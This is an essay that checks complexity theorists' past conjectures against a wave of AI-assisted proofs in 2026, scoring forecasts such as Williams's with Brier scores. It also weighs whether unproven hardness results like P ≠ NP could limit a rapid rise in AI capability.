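On 10 June 2026 Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine, separately or working together". Some of his reasons were out of date within months. He said that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress, but OpenAI's October figures of 372 results from about 4,000 problems imply about ten failures for each success. He saw a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial problem that AI had just solved and the Millennium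 problems. Within six months AI had helped to produce machine-checked proofs on the Millennium side of it. He also complained that he couldn't get an AI to write a complete Lean proof that P is closed under complement (swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a problem in P gives another problem in P), but by October two companies had formalised the refutation of ETH.

His main reason is still a good one. To prove P ≠ NP, one must rule out even algorithms that have no visible connection with the problem they solve. Gasarch had given him a silly example for clique, an algorithm that calculates the network's eigenvalues (numbers derived from its table of links) and answers "yes" if two of them in prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/k. This algorithm doesn't work, but a proof has to rule out every algorithm like it. Theorists' only general method for doing this is to simulate the algorithm,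 which runs into the relativization barrier.

Fortnow suggested two easier targets, showing that every problem in BPP has a deterministic subexponential-time algorithm and showing that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm. He predicted that attempts at these would also fail. Proving either would be a better sign that a proof of P ≠ NP is near than another famous theorem in number theory would be, because it would require some control over general algorithms.

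One reader of the post doubted that AI would be good at proofs in complexity theory, because the field has little structure and few results to learn from, but thought it might do better at designing algorithms. The algorithm that refuted ETH came four months later. Another reader thought that the shortest proof of P ≠ NP might combine three or four distant areas of mathematics, more than any one person is expert in, and that AI could therefore find it. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson notes theorists had regarded as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, are closer to what this reader hoped for than to what Fortnow forecast.

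Prediction markets moved in the same direction. Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?*, which counts only solutions in which AI supplies a key part, rose from 33% in December 2025 to 45% in May 2026. In late November the writer Patrick McKenzie reported that real-money markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier.

The jump from 5% to 50% looks too large. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by now if someone will settle P versus NP before 2028, and a 5% chance otherwise. The proof then raises the odds of P versus NP being settled before 2028 tenfold, from 1:19 to about 1:2, and the probability to 34%. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which came out the same week, justify some further increase. Either the traders overreacted or 5% was already too low.

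The markets also gave about a 16% chance of a resolution before the end of 2026, which was then 37 days away. If that rate continued, the chance by the end of 2027 would be around 85%, but the market price was only a little over 50%. The two prices are consistent only if traders thought that a company might already have a solution and be about to announce it. Alpöge had told Anthropic's chief executive about his proof only days before publishing it.

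## How well calibrated have complexity theorists been?

Predicting which way a problem will be resolved matters more than predicting when, but theorists' predictions about answers are hard to score. Gasarch's third poll asked about eight open statements, and nobody had settled any of them by December 2026. To test theorists' judgement, we therefore have to collect their beliefs from papers, blogs and recollections, which rarely give a probability.

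### Which beliefs turned out to be true?

The table lists twenty beliefs that theorists seem to have shared and the year each was settled. It counts the AI companies' proofs as correct, as a November post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog did, though the matrix multiplication result is still provisional.

| Year | Belief | Evidence that theorists held it | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Parity needs large constant-depth circuits | Little on record | Yes |
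| 1986 | Constant-width programs for majority need exponential length | 1983 paper by four specialists | No |
| 1987 | NL ≠ coNL | Recollections decades later | No |
| 1989 | Interactive proofs can't handle all of coNP | Babai's recollection in 1990 | No |
| 2002 | Testing for primes is in P | Fortnow, looking back in 2018 | Yes |
| 2004 | Finding routes in two-way networks takes logarithmic memory | Fortnow, looking back in 2018 | Yes |
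| 2010 | NEXP lacks small constant-depth circuits with counting gates | Fortnow, looking back in 2018 | Yes |
| 2016 | The Walsh–Hadamard matrix is rigid | Several papers assumed it | No |
| 2017 | Every constraint problem is in P or NP-complete | Published conjecture, 1993 | Yes |
| 2019 | Sensitivity conjecture | Open question since 1992 | Yes |
| 2020 | Tsirelson's two descriptions of entangled provers agree | His own claim, later doubted | No |
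| 2021 | Some simple polynomials need large constant-depth circuits | Follows from VP ≠ VNP | Yes |
| 2025 | A computation of t steps can need almost t memory | Williams's account; two papers assumed it | No |
| 2026 | ETH | Scattered remarks; Williams's 70% | No |
| 2026 | 3SUM, shortest-paths and hyperclique conjectures | Many papers assumed them | No |
| 2026 | Some quantum operations stay hard with any oracle | Aaronson's account | No |
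| 2026 | L = BPL | Aaronson's account; Williams's 95% for a weaker claim | Yes |
| 2026 | Constant-depth quantum circuits can't compute parity | Open question since 1999 | Yes |
| 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | Wide agreement but no poll | Yes |
| 2026 | Matrix multiplication has exponent 2 | Follows from Strassen's 1994 conjecture | No (provisional) |

Constant-depth circuits have a fixed number of layers, but each gate can take any number of inputs. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1981 that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity, and Miklós Ajtai proved it independently. The 2021 theorem is about algebraic circuits with a fixed number of alternating layers of addition and multiplication. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022), the three researchers who proved it found "a very silly way"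 around an obstacle in decades-old work by Nisan and Wigderson. One of them, Srikanth Srinivasan, said they hadn't thought this was possible. They had expected the theorem to be true but overestimated how hard it was to prove.

In 1993, Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured that each type of problem in a class that includes 3-SAT and map colouring is either in P or NP-complete. In these problems, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. The sensitivity conjecture is that if a yes/no function is complicated by any of several standard measures, some input has many bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone.

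The table omits the Unique Games Conjecture because theorists were divided about it, and SETH because we know of few people who were confident in it.

Ten of the twenty beliefs were true and ten were false. That is far below 95%, but the split depends on which beliefs the table includes. Counting 3SUM, shortest paths and hyperclique separately would lower the proportion to ten out of 22, and adding every unsurprising theorem of the past forty years would make the record look much better.

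The evidence for what people believed is also weak. Only ETH and L = BPL have anything like a probability published beforehand, and people's memories change once they know the answer. For example, Aaronson said in 2026 that nobody had seriously doubted L = BPL, but in 2019 Gasarch said that L = RL, a slightly weaker statement, seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier, and added, "Maybe it's not true!"

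### How does the Brier score work?

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Because ETH is false, someone who gave it a 95% chance scores 0.95² = 0.9025, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. If ETH had been true, the first person would have scored 0.0025 and the second would still have scored 0.25.

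Stating your real confidence gives you the best expected score. If you think a claim is 70% likely and say 70%, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. If you say 95% to sound decisive, it is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27.

A theorist who had given 95% to all twenty beliefs in the table would have an average score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Answering 95% every time scores better than answering 50% only if at most five of the twenty beliefs fail. This theorist is hypothetical, as we don't know of anyone who gave 95% to all twenty.

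### How good were Williams's estimates?

Ryan Williams's 2019 paper has the longest list of published probabilities that we can score. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces his table of fourteen open statements. Four of them are now known to be false, and the rest are still open.

| Statement | Williams's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 70% | False | 0.4900 |
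| SETH | 25% | False | 0.0625 |
| NSETH | 15% | False | 0.0225 |
| L ≠ RL | 5% | False | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.1444 |

NSETH, a stronger version of SETH, is the hypothesis that even checking a written proof that a formula has no solution takes about 2ⁿ steps as clauses get wider. A deterministic algorithm that solves k-SAT faster than that refutes NSETH, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the algorithm. OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic, so it refutes all three hypotheses. OpenAI also proved that L = BPL. This makes L ≠ RL false, because RL, a class of problems that randomised machines can solve with logarithmic memory, lies between L and BPL.

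Williams's average score of 0.144 is better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% each time. It is also almost exactly the 0.143 he should have expected if his probabilities were right. That expected score is the average, over the four statements, of the probability times one minus the probability, which for ETH is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The match is partly luck, because the list contains only two separate tests. NSETH implies SETH, which implies ETH, so when ETH failed, the other two failed with it. By his estimates, there was a 30% chance of that, and about a 29% chance that all four conjectures would fail if L ≠ RL is independent of the others. If ETH had survived and the other three had failed, his average would have been 0.044.

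Taken literally, his numbers also imply that the refutation of ETH, which he gave 70%, should have cut his confidence in P ≠ NP from 80% to one third and in P ≠ PSPACE from 90% to two thirds. He doesn't seem to have published new values. If he does not accept these updates, at least one of his original figures did not represent his real opinion.

Other people's forecasts are harder to score. The size of Aaronson's revision to P ≠ NP implied that he had given ETH about 40%, which would score 0.16. Gasarch's "1-for-4" on his favourite hardness assumptions would score 0.61 if he had held each at 90%, but he didn't give probabilities. In a 2018 comment on the blog Computational Complexity, a reader wrote that the 2-to-2 theorem had changed their view of the Unique Games Conjecture from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true". Two years later, in Lipton's post on P = NP, Regan wrote that both that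 conjecture and "(S)ETH" had "gone less clear". The reader was right about the Unique Games Conjecture and Regan was right to doubt ETH and SETH, but neither gave a probability from which to calculate a Brier score.

Seto believed SETH was false and had a research grant to try to refute it. He admitted he had no real evidence, writing that he somehow just couldn't believe it. He was right, but one correct hunch is little evidence of how reliable his hunches are.

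### Twenty claims are not twenty tests

If theorists hold twenty independent claims with 95% confidence in each, we should expect one to be false. There is a 36% chance that none will be false and less than an 8% chance that three or more will be. The chance that exactly ten will be false, as in the table, is about one in a hundred million. If the table were a fair sample of independent claims held at 95%, theorists would clearly be overconfident.

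The claims are not independent, however. One algorithm can refute both ETH and SETH, for example. If a theorist gives 95% to each of twenty claims that are either all true or all false, there is a 95% chance that none will fail and a 5% chance that all twenty will. The expected number of failures is still one, but we would never see exactly one, and even a perfectly calibrated theorist could be wrong about all twenty.

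Conjectures can also fail together without implying each other. The algorithms that refuted ETH and the hyperclique conjecture share an idea, and the 3SUM and shortest-paths algorithms came from Anthropic around the same time. Nobody had shown that ETH implies the 3SUM conjecture or the reverse, but belief in both rested on the mistaken assumption that researchers had already found the main kinds of algorithm.

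True beliefs are linked too. Anyone who believed VP ≠ VNP also had to believe the 2021 theorem, because a polynomial with no small algebraic circuits has no small constant-depth ones. Counting both as successes credits theorists twice for one judgement.

### Do theorists always underestimate algorithms?

Most of the errors are in the same direction. The next table sorts the twenty beliefs by whether they claimed that something was hard or impossible, that it was easy, or neither.

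| Kind of belief | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Something is hard or impossible | 5 | 8 |
| Something is easy | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

In eight of the ten failures, theorists underestimated what an algorithm or a limited machine could do. But they were right that constant-depth circuits and their quantum counterparts can't compute parity, so we can't assume that every limited machine is stronger than it looks.

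The belief that matrix multiplication has exponent 2 is also a clear candidate for an error in the other direction. OpenAI's November paper claims that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*. For matrices with a million rows, that is about 16 trillion operations, compared with about one trillion for an exponent of 2. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* reports that OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research output that may contain errors.

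If OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is right, many of its sceptics had also expected too much of algorithms.

We should also expect mistaken beliefs that a problem is easy to stay hidden longer, because exposing one requires a lower bound. In Gasarch's third poll, for example, 70% of the experts thought that graph isomorphism is in P. Gasarch pointed out that proving them wrong would also prove P ≠ NP, because the problem is in NP. The eight-to-one ratio among detected errors is therefore a poor guide to the ratio among all the errors theorists make.

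### How the record is biased

The difficulty of proving lower bounds also distorts the overall success rate. Suppose theorists believe 100 hardness conjectures and are right about 90 of them. Over some period, researchers refute half of the ten false ones but prove only 5% of the true ones. That makes five refutations and four or five proofs, a success rate of about 47%. Theorists would appear to do no better than chance, although their true rate is 90%.

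Of the thirteen hardness beliefs in the table, five were true and eight were false. If false conjectures are ten times as likely to be settled as true ones, the odds that a typical hardness belief is true are 50 to 8, a probability of about 86%. If they are equally likely to be settled, the probability is about 38%. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the record is compatible with theorists being quite good or quite bad at judging hardness.

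Surprises also get more attention than expected results, which was Fortnow's complaint about the case for P = NP. The table includes all three theorems that he said had "surprised no one," but someone writing a history of wrong guesses would have no reason to mention them.

Another problem is that researchers don't necessarily believe the conjectures they publish. The abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* says that ETH and SETH have many consequences whether they are true or false, and that either answer would give a unified picture. Seto suspected that people who proved results by assuming SETH didn't believe it and were offering ways to refute it.

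An even clearer example comes from combinatorics. In 2006 Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai conjectured that a simple estimate of when a random network starts to contain a given structure is never off by more than a logarithmic factor. Kalai recalls that they considered it "outrageous—and likely false". Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham later proved it. Treating the conjecture as something Kahn and Kalai believed would give them credit for a prediction they didn't make.

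Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed BosonSampling, an experiment with particles of light that they argued ordinary computers can't imitate efficiently. Their argument assumed that the permanent of a random matrix is rarely close to zero. Their need for this conjecture was not evidence that it was true, but it seems to have been right. Aaronson reported in August 2026 that Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung had announced a proof, sixteen years after the conjecture and after many failed attempts, including one by Terence Tao.

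### Are mathematicians' conjectures usually true?

We could compare complexity theorists' record with the success rate of conjectures in general, but Hisano and Sornette's statistical study measured how long conjectures stay open, not how often they turn out to be true. In 2019, the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP described data about people's expectations as "scant", apart from bets and polls on P versus NP.

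Lipton asked in 2024 whether problems are usually solved the way people guessed. He gave the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, as an example of a right guess. He listed Fermat's Last Theorem as a wrong guess, although it turned out to be true. He also thought it unclear which way to guess on the Riemann hypothesis. Two readers disagreed about what experts believed. One said he knew of no expert who doubted the hypothesis, and the other thought that the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko took seriously the possibility that it was false.

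In 2026, Alpöge's proof confirmed the Riemann hypothesis, but two other well-known conjectures failed. One was Connes's conjecture that certain groups are determined by their algebras. The other was Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, among points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI model refuted it in May and that independent mathematicians checked the proof. As with ETH, people had underestimated what a clever construction could achieve.

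A better study would fix a list of open problems, record what specialists expect for each, and wait for the answers. The roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model would have made a good list. The model settled 372 of them, so if specialists had written down their guesses in advance, we would now have hundreds of outcomes to score instead of twenty. The sample would still favour problems that were easier for the model, but nobody could have chosen them after seeing the answers.

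### Does the record apply to P ≠ NP?

Those who doubt P ≠ NP, such as Viola and Williams, argue that the failure of ETH weakens the case for it. Theorists came to believe both conjectures in much the same way, from failed searches and from limits that seemed to match. That reasoning failed for ETH, and similar reasoning failed for 3SUM and shortest paths, so it deserves less trust when applied to P ≠ NP, even though that is a weaker claim.

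The opposite view is that P ≠ NP is a different kind of claim from most of those that failed. Of the thirteen hardness beliefs in the table, four were fairly exact quantitative claims, and all four were false: the ones about the rigidity of the Walsh–Hadamard matrix and the memory needed for t steps, ETH, and the group of conjectures that includes 3SUM. The other nine were broader claims that some type of machine can't do a task at all, or can't do it with reasonable resources, and five of those were true. Of the five broad claims settled since 1990, four were true, and the exception was about quantum operations with an oracle.

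Exact conjectures are easier to refute than broad ones like P ≠ NP, because a slightly faster algorithm is enough, as happened with 3SUM. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.01) steps would be astonishing, but it would not refute P ≠ NP.

This is a good reason to trust P ≠ NP more than the table's overall success rate suggests, but the supporting cases are weaker than they look. Four of the five broad claims that proved true concern constant-depth circuits. The fifth, VP ≠ VNP, covers only machines that add and multiply. No conjectured limit on ordinary polynomial-time computers has yet been proved for a problem in NP, so the record has nothing directly comparable to P ≠ NP.

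Some arguments for P ≠ NP don't depend on theorists' past success. Boaz Barak warned in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012) that there can be "too much skepticism in science" and agreed with Aaronson that other sciences would already have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. Regan thought the strongest evidence was the sharp and sometimes strange boundary between easy and hard problems. For example, it is easy to count the solutions of certain quadratic equations modulo 4 if each variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but apparently hard if each can only be 0 or 1. He asked why such a boundary would appear if P = NP and counting were easy too.

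The proof of Feder and Vardi's conjecture gives Regan less support than it seems to. It shows that a large family of problems divides into two groups, but this would be trivially true if P = NP, because every problem in the family would then be in P. The proof confirms that theorists know where the boundary would be if P ≠ NP, but not that the problems on its two sides differ in difficulty.

Even a much better record would not be enough to show whether 95% or 99% is the right confidence in P ≠ NP. Suppose twenty independent conjectures as broad as this one had been settled, and theorists had been right about all of them. The chance of that is 82% if their true success rate is 99% and 36% if it is 95%, so a perfect record would favour the higher rate by only 2.3 to 1.

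## How much weight can arguments about AI takeoff put on unproven hardness?

Hardness conjectures also come up in debates about an AI "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capability, usually because AI systems take over designing their successors. Some sceptics argue that a takeoff would soon run into problems that no computer can solve quickly, while some who expect a takeoff rely on the claim that machines will find far better algorithms than people have. Nobody has proved either side's assumptions about running times.

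### The argument from hardness

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes two versions of the sceptical argument before trying to refute it. One is from the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks that creating a mind twice as intelligent is more than twice as hard. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, a system twice as capable as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or 1.41, times as capable as the team, which is about 70% as capable as the system itself. Naam lists the travelling salesman problem, simulating quantum systems and some kinds of protein folding as exponentially hard, and suspects that raising intelligence may be like them.

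The other is by Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer. He argues that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who work on them "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

In general form, the argument has four premises:

1. The tasks that would make an AI system powerful, such as planning, design and proving theorems, include hard problems.
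2. Those problems have no fast algorithm.
3. Their hardness matters at the sizes that occur in practice.
4. Approximate answers, methods that work on typical inputs and better hardware provide no way round it.

If all four are true, extra computing power achieves very little. With a million times more hardware, a program that tries every setting of the variables in a 3-SAT problem could handle only 20 more variables, because 2^20 is about a million. The best algorithms from before 2026 could handle about 51 more. Naam makes a similar point about chemistry, which is still hard to simulate although computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. With a trillion times more computing power, a method that takes N² steps can handle a system a million times larger, but a method that takes 2^N steps can handle only 40 more particles.

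Different versions of the argument rely on different conjectures.

| Claim about hardness | What it needs | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers to NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Open |
| The time for 3-SAT grows exponentially | ETH | Refuted |
| The time for 3-SAT grows almost exponentially | Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open |
| Approximate answers are hard beyond a certain quality | P ≠ NP, and for some problems also the UGC | P ≠ NP open, UGC has a machine-checked proof |
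| Typical inputs are hard too | Average-case hardness, which is stronger than P ≠ NP | Open |
| Quantum computers don't help enough | No quantum computer can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, also stronger than P ≠ NP | Open |
| Inputs of a given size, such as 1,000 variables, are hard | None of the standard conjectures | Almost nothing proved |

The last row, which corresponds to the third premise, is the largest gap. P ≠ NP is about inputs that grow without limit, so it gives no bound at any particular size.

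### Chess is provably hard, and computers win at it

The second premise needs no conjecture for some games. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n × n board, with more pieces as the board grows, is as hard as any problem in EXP. No polynomial-time algorithm can decide who wins from every position, because such an algorithm would put all of EXP into P, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

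This depends on the rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out ordinary chess's fifty-move rule, which allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. If that rule applies, games have polynomial length and the problem is in PSPACE, so its hardness depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE. The rules matter in Go too. Gwern says that deciding the winner is in PSPACE, but J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under Japanese rules is as hard as anything in EXP.

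These theorems don't apply to an ordinary 8 × 8 board. It has a fixed number of positions, so a program with a big enough table could look up the right move in constant time. The theorems don't rule out such a program, even though its table could not fit on Earth.

Chess engines can beat the best humans without playing perfectly. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading engine in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, its advantage grows over a match, and it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

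Myhrvold argued that hard problems would keep people in work, and in the same passage he used chess and Go as examples of impressive AI performance. Gwern points out that these games are hard in just the way Myhrvold meant, and that computers had already won at them.

Aaronson argues, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people, not polynomial-time algorithms for every NP problem.

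### Do hard problems stay hard at realistic sizes?

Gwern's essay is mostly a list of ways to get around hardness, such as accepting approximate answers, using algorithms that do well on typical inputs, specialising in one kind of input, or changing the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that steers badly can follow lines painted on the floor.

Several of the examples involve NP-complete problems:

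- Researchers have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly.
- By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was provably within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.
- A program that turns planning problems into SAT solved one with 19.89 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

A program that tried every setting could not finish on even 200 variables. These formulas are easier because they come from highly structured planning problems. Without that structure, much smaller formulas are hard. Solvers struggle to prove that random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable have no solution, even with only several hundred variables.

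So the third premise is true of some inputs and false of others, and the argument needs it to be true of the inputs that matter for AI progress. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. In a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay, titled *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter replied that complexity is a decent heuristic, since an n log n running time is good evidence that a problem is easy in practice and being outside P is good evidence that it is hard. The commenter added that the relevant measure is the average-case complexity of an approximate answer, not the worst-case complexity of an exact one.

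Theorists know least about that measure. For problems such as set cover, they know how good an approximation can be before finding it becomes NP-hard, but these results also concern the worst case. Hardly any theorems cover the inputs an AI research team would face.

Gwern also rejects the assumption that small improvements have small consequences. Among animals, extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse (760 million against 71 million) and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern doubts that their intelligence differs by anywhere near as much, yet humans have remade the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) similarly frames the takeoff question as how much further cognitive ability a system gets by reinvesting the ability it has. It draws its evidence from human evolution, the history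 of computer hardware and chess programs. That is the right kind of evidence, because the answer depends on rates of return at particular sizes, which hardness conjectures don't describe.

### A claimed proof that machines can't learn to be human-like

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most formal attempt to derive a limit on AI from hardness. They claim to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, and conclude that any AI systems made in the next few decades will be "decoys" that only look like human minds.

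They imagine an engineer with ideal data, which consists of error-free pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The task is to find a program, no longer than K bits, that picks human behaviours slightly more often than chance would. The method only has to work on a small but noticeable fraction of attempts. They also grant that human thinking is a kind of computation, so that a suitable program exists.

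The proof works as follows:

1. Take a list of random strings, each with a label of 0 or 1. Someone guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to tell which.
2. Suppose that a fast learning method exists. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
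3. Test the resulting program on new strings. If it gets 51% right on 40,000 of them, that is four standard errors above 50%, so a short program almost certainly predicts every label. If repeated attempts never beat 50%, no such program exists.
4. The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem, and every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm.

Theorists believe that NP is not contained in BPP, so they believe the conclusion of step 4 is false and no such learning method exists. P ≠ NP alone would not be enough to rule out such a method unless P = BPP.

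Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 2. The strings and labels come from an arbitrary source, so the learning method has to work on every source of data, but the engineer only wanted one that works on human behaviour. The proof shows that no fast method learns everything a short program can compute, which theorists have known in some form since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

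Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also prove false claims. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the proof would show that computers can't learn to recognise those images, which they have done since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to separate dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might be an instance of 2-SAT, which is easy.

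A simple program shows how different human behaviour is from an arbitrary source. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are appropriate in each situation, so a random choice is right 1% of the time. If silence is appropriate in 5% of situations, a program that always stays silent is right 5% of the time. This is enough to clear the theorem's low bar for beating chance, though the program has learned nothing. The theorem still holds because it concerns the worst possible source, for which no method can reliably clear that bar.

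Guerzhoy considers a possible way to repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to predict as a cipher. Encrypting messages with a secret random key is one example. If the key is missing from the data, neither machines nor people could learn to predict the messages, so the example wouldn't distinguish machines from humans. He says a repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable behaviour is interesting in itself. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

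Even a correct theorem of this kind would leave two gaps in an argument against takeoff. First, Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take astronomical resources, but NP-hardness does not imply a specific resource requirement for any particular problem size. Second, the theorem is about imitating people. Chess engines became stronger than people without playing like them, and an AI system could design better AI without behaving like a human researcher.

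Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises another difficulty with arguing that, if P ≠ NP, no physical process can produce beings with human-level language in a reasonable time. A physical process on Earth did produce them, so if the argument is right, either P = NP or humans are an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it is easier to doubt P ≠ NP, since some theorists already do. One could also reject the claim that the task is intractable, as the LessWrong commenter did by saying that if complexity really ruled out general intelligence, we wouldn't have it.

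### A sceptical argument without conjectures

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) argues against a rapid takeoff without using any hardness conjecture. It targets a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. In the simplest case, a system whose intelligence starts at 1 reaches about 22,000 after ten periods of exponential growth, but only 11 after ten periods of linear growth.

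Benthall then looks at prediction, which is part of most intelligent tasks, and lists four ways to get better at it:

- **Accuracy** can't exceed a perfect calculation.
- **Speed** can't exceed what the hardware allows.
- **Prior assumptions**, by definition, are whatever the system did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them.
- **Data** has no such limit, but the system has to collect it from the world.

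Benthall concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting its own code, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data. Benthall also says that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

Benthall's argument is weakest on how far today's systems are from the limits. Hardware limits how fast any algorithm can run, but the known lower bounds are so weak that theorists don't know how close today's algorithms are to the best possible ones. A system could therefore become much faster before it reached Benthall's limit. The point about data is stronger, because no algorithm can extract information that the data doesn't contain, even if P = NP.

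### Which premise matters most?

The next table gives each of the four premises of the hardness argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The starting values are 0.9 that the important tasks include hard problems, 0.99 that P ≠ NP, 0.3 that the hardness matters at realistic problem sizes, and 0.2 that there is no way around it. Multiplying them gives a 5.3% chance that the argument is sound. Each row changes only one premise's probability.

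| Premise | Lower value | Argument sound | Higher value | Argument sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important tasks include hard problems | 0.70 | 4.2% | 1.00 | 5.9% |
| P ≠ NP | 0.80 | 4.3% | 0.99 | 5.3% |
| Hardness matters at realistic sizes | 0.10 | 1.8% | 0.80 | 14.3% |
| No way round it | 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.70 | 18.7% |

The range for P ≠ NP covers nearly the full range of published estimates, from Williams's 80% to Aaronson's 99% in 2014, and moving across it changes the result by one percentage point. The other ranges are illustrative, but people who have thought about AI could easily disagree by that much about the last two premises, and moving across those ranges changes the result by a factor of eight or more.

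Doubts about P ≠ NP matter more to someone who finds the argument convincing. If its four premises have probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.9, the argument has a 76% chance of being sound. Lowering P ≠ NP from 0.99 to 0.80 reduces that noticeably, to 62%, but lowering the third premise from 0.9 to 0.3 instead reduces it to 25%.

These figures still exaggerate the importance of P ≠ NP, because the argument depends on the weaker claim that no usable fast algorithm exists. If P = NP but the algorithm takes n^1000 steps, as Knuth might expect, the problems are just as hard in practice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that P = NP and, if so, a 90% chance that any such algorithm would be useless. The chance that no usable algorithm exists is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 98%. With a 1% chance that P = NP, it is 99.9%. In the first example, the argument's chance of being sound moves from 5.4% to 5.3%.

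### What the fall of ETH did to the argument

The refutation of ETH in October 2026 is a test of how much these arguments depend on conjectures. A sceptic whose second premise was "3-SAT takes exponential time" would have lost that premise. But no one's problems became easier to solve, because the new algorithms beat the old ones only on formulas far too large to exist. The refutation therefore didn't affect the sceptic's practical claim that some formulas are out of reach.

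Most theorists who used ETH treated it as plausible for 27 years, and during that time engineers were solving industrial formulas with millions of variables. ETH did not rule this out, because the formulas the engineers cared about were not the worst cases. So the conjecture was a poor guide to practice while people believed it, just as its failure was a poor guide to what would change.

Geekweek suggested the result showed that computational barriers can be overcome more easily than expected, which might one day threaten encryption. But breaking encryption in practice would require an algorithm that is fast on keys of the sizes people use, and the 2026 results on 3-SAT are not a step towards one.

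### The benefits of P = NP without P = NP

Fortnow is close to 100% confident that P ≠ NP, but he doesn't see hardness as a great obstacle to AI. In a June 2026 post on Computational Complexity, he separated the formal problem from the looser idea that if we can check an answer efficiently, we can find it efficiently. He thinks AI and other advances in computing have already brought most of the benefits that would follow if that idea were true, while codes remain unbroken.

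An AI could do the useful tasks well without being able to break codes, even though a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would deliver both, because the two kinds of task differ in three ways. A translation or a delivery schedule can be good without being perfect, but a key that is 99% correct usually decrypts nothing. Human languages and road networks have regularities that a program can learn, but a good key is random. Cipher designers can also choose keys long enough that even improved hardware could not try them all. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take around 10^13 years.

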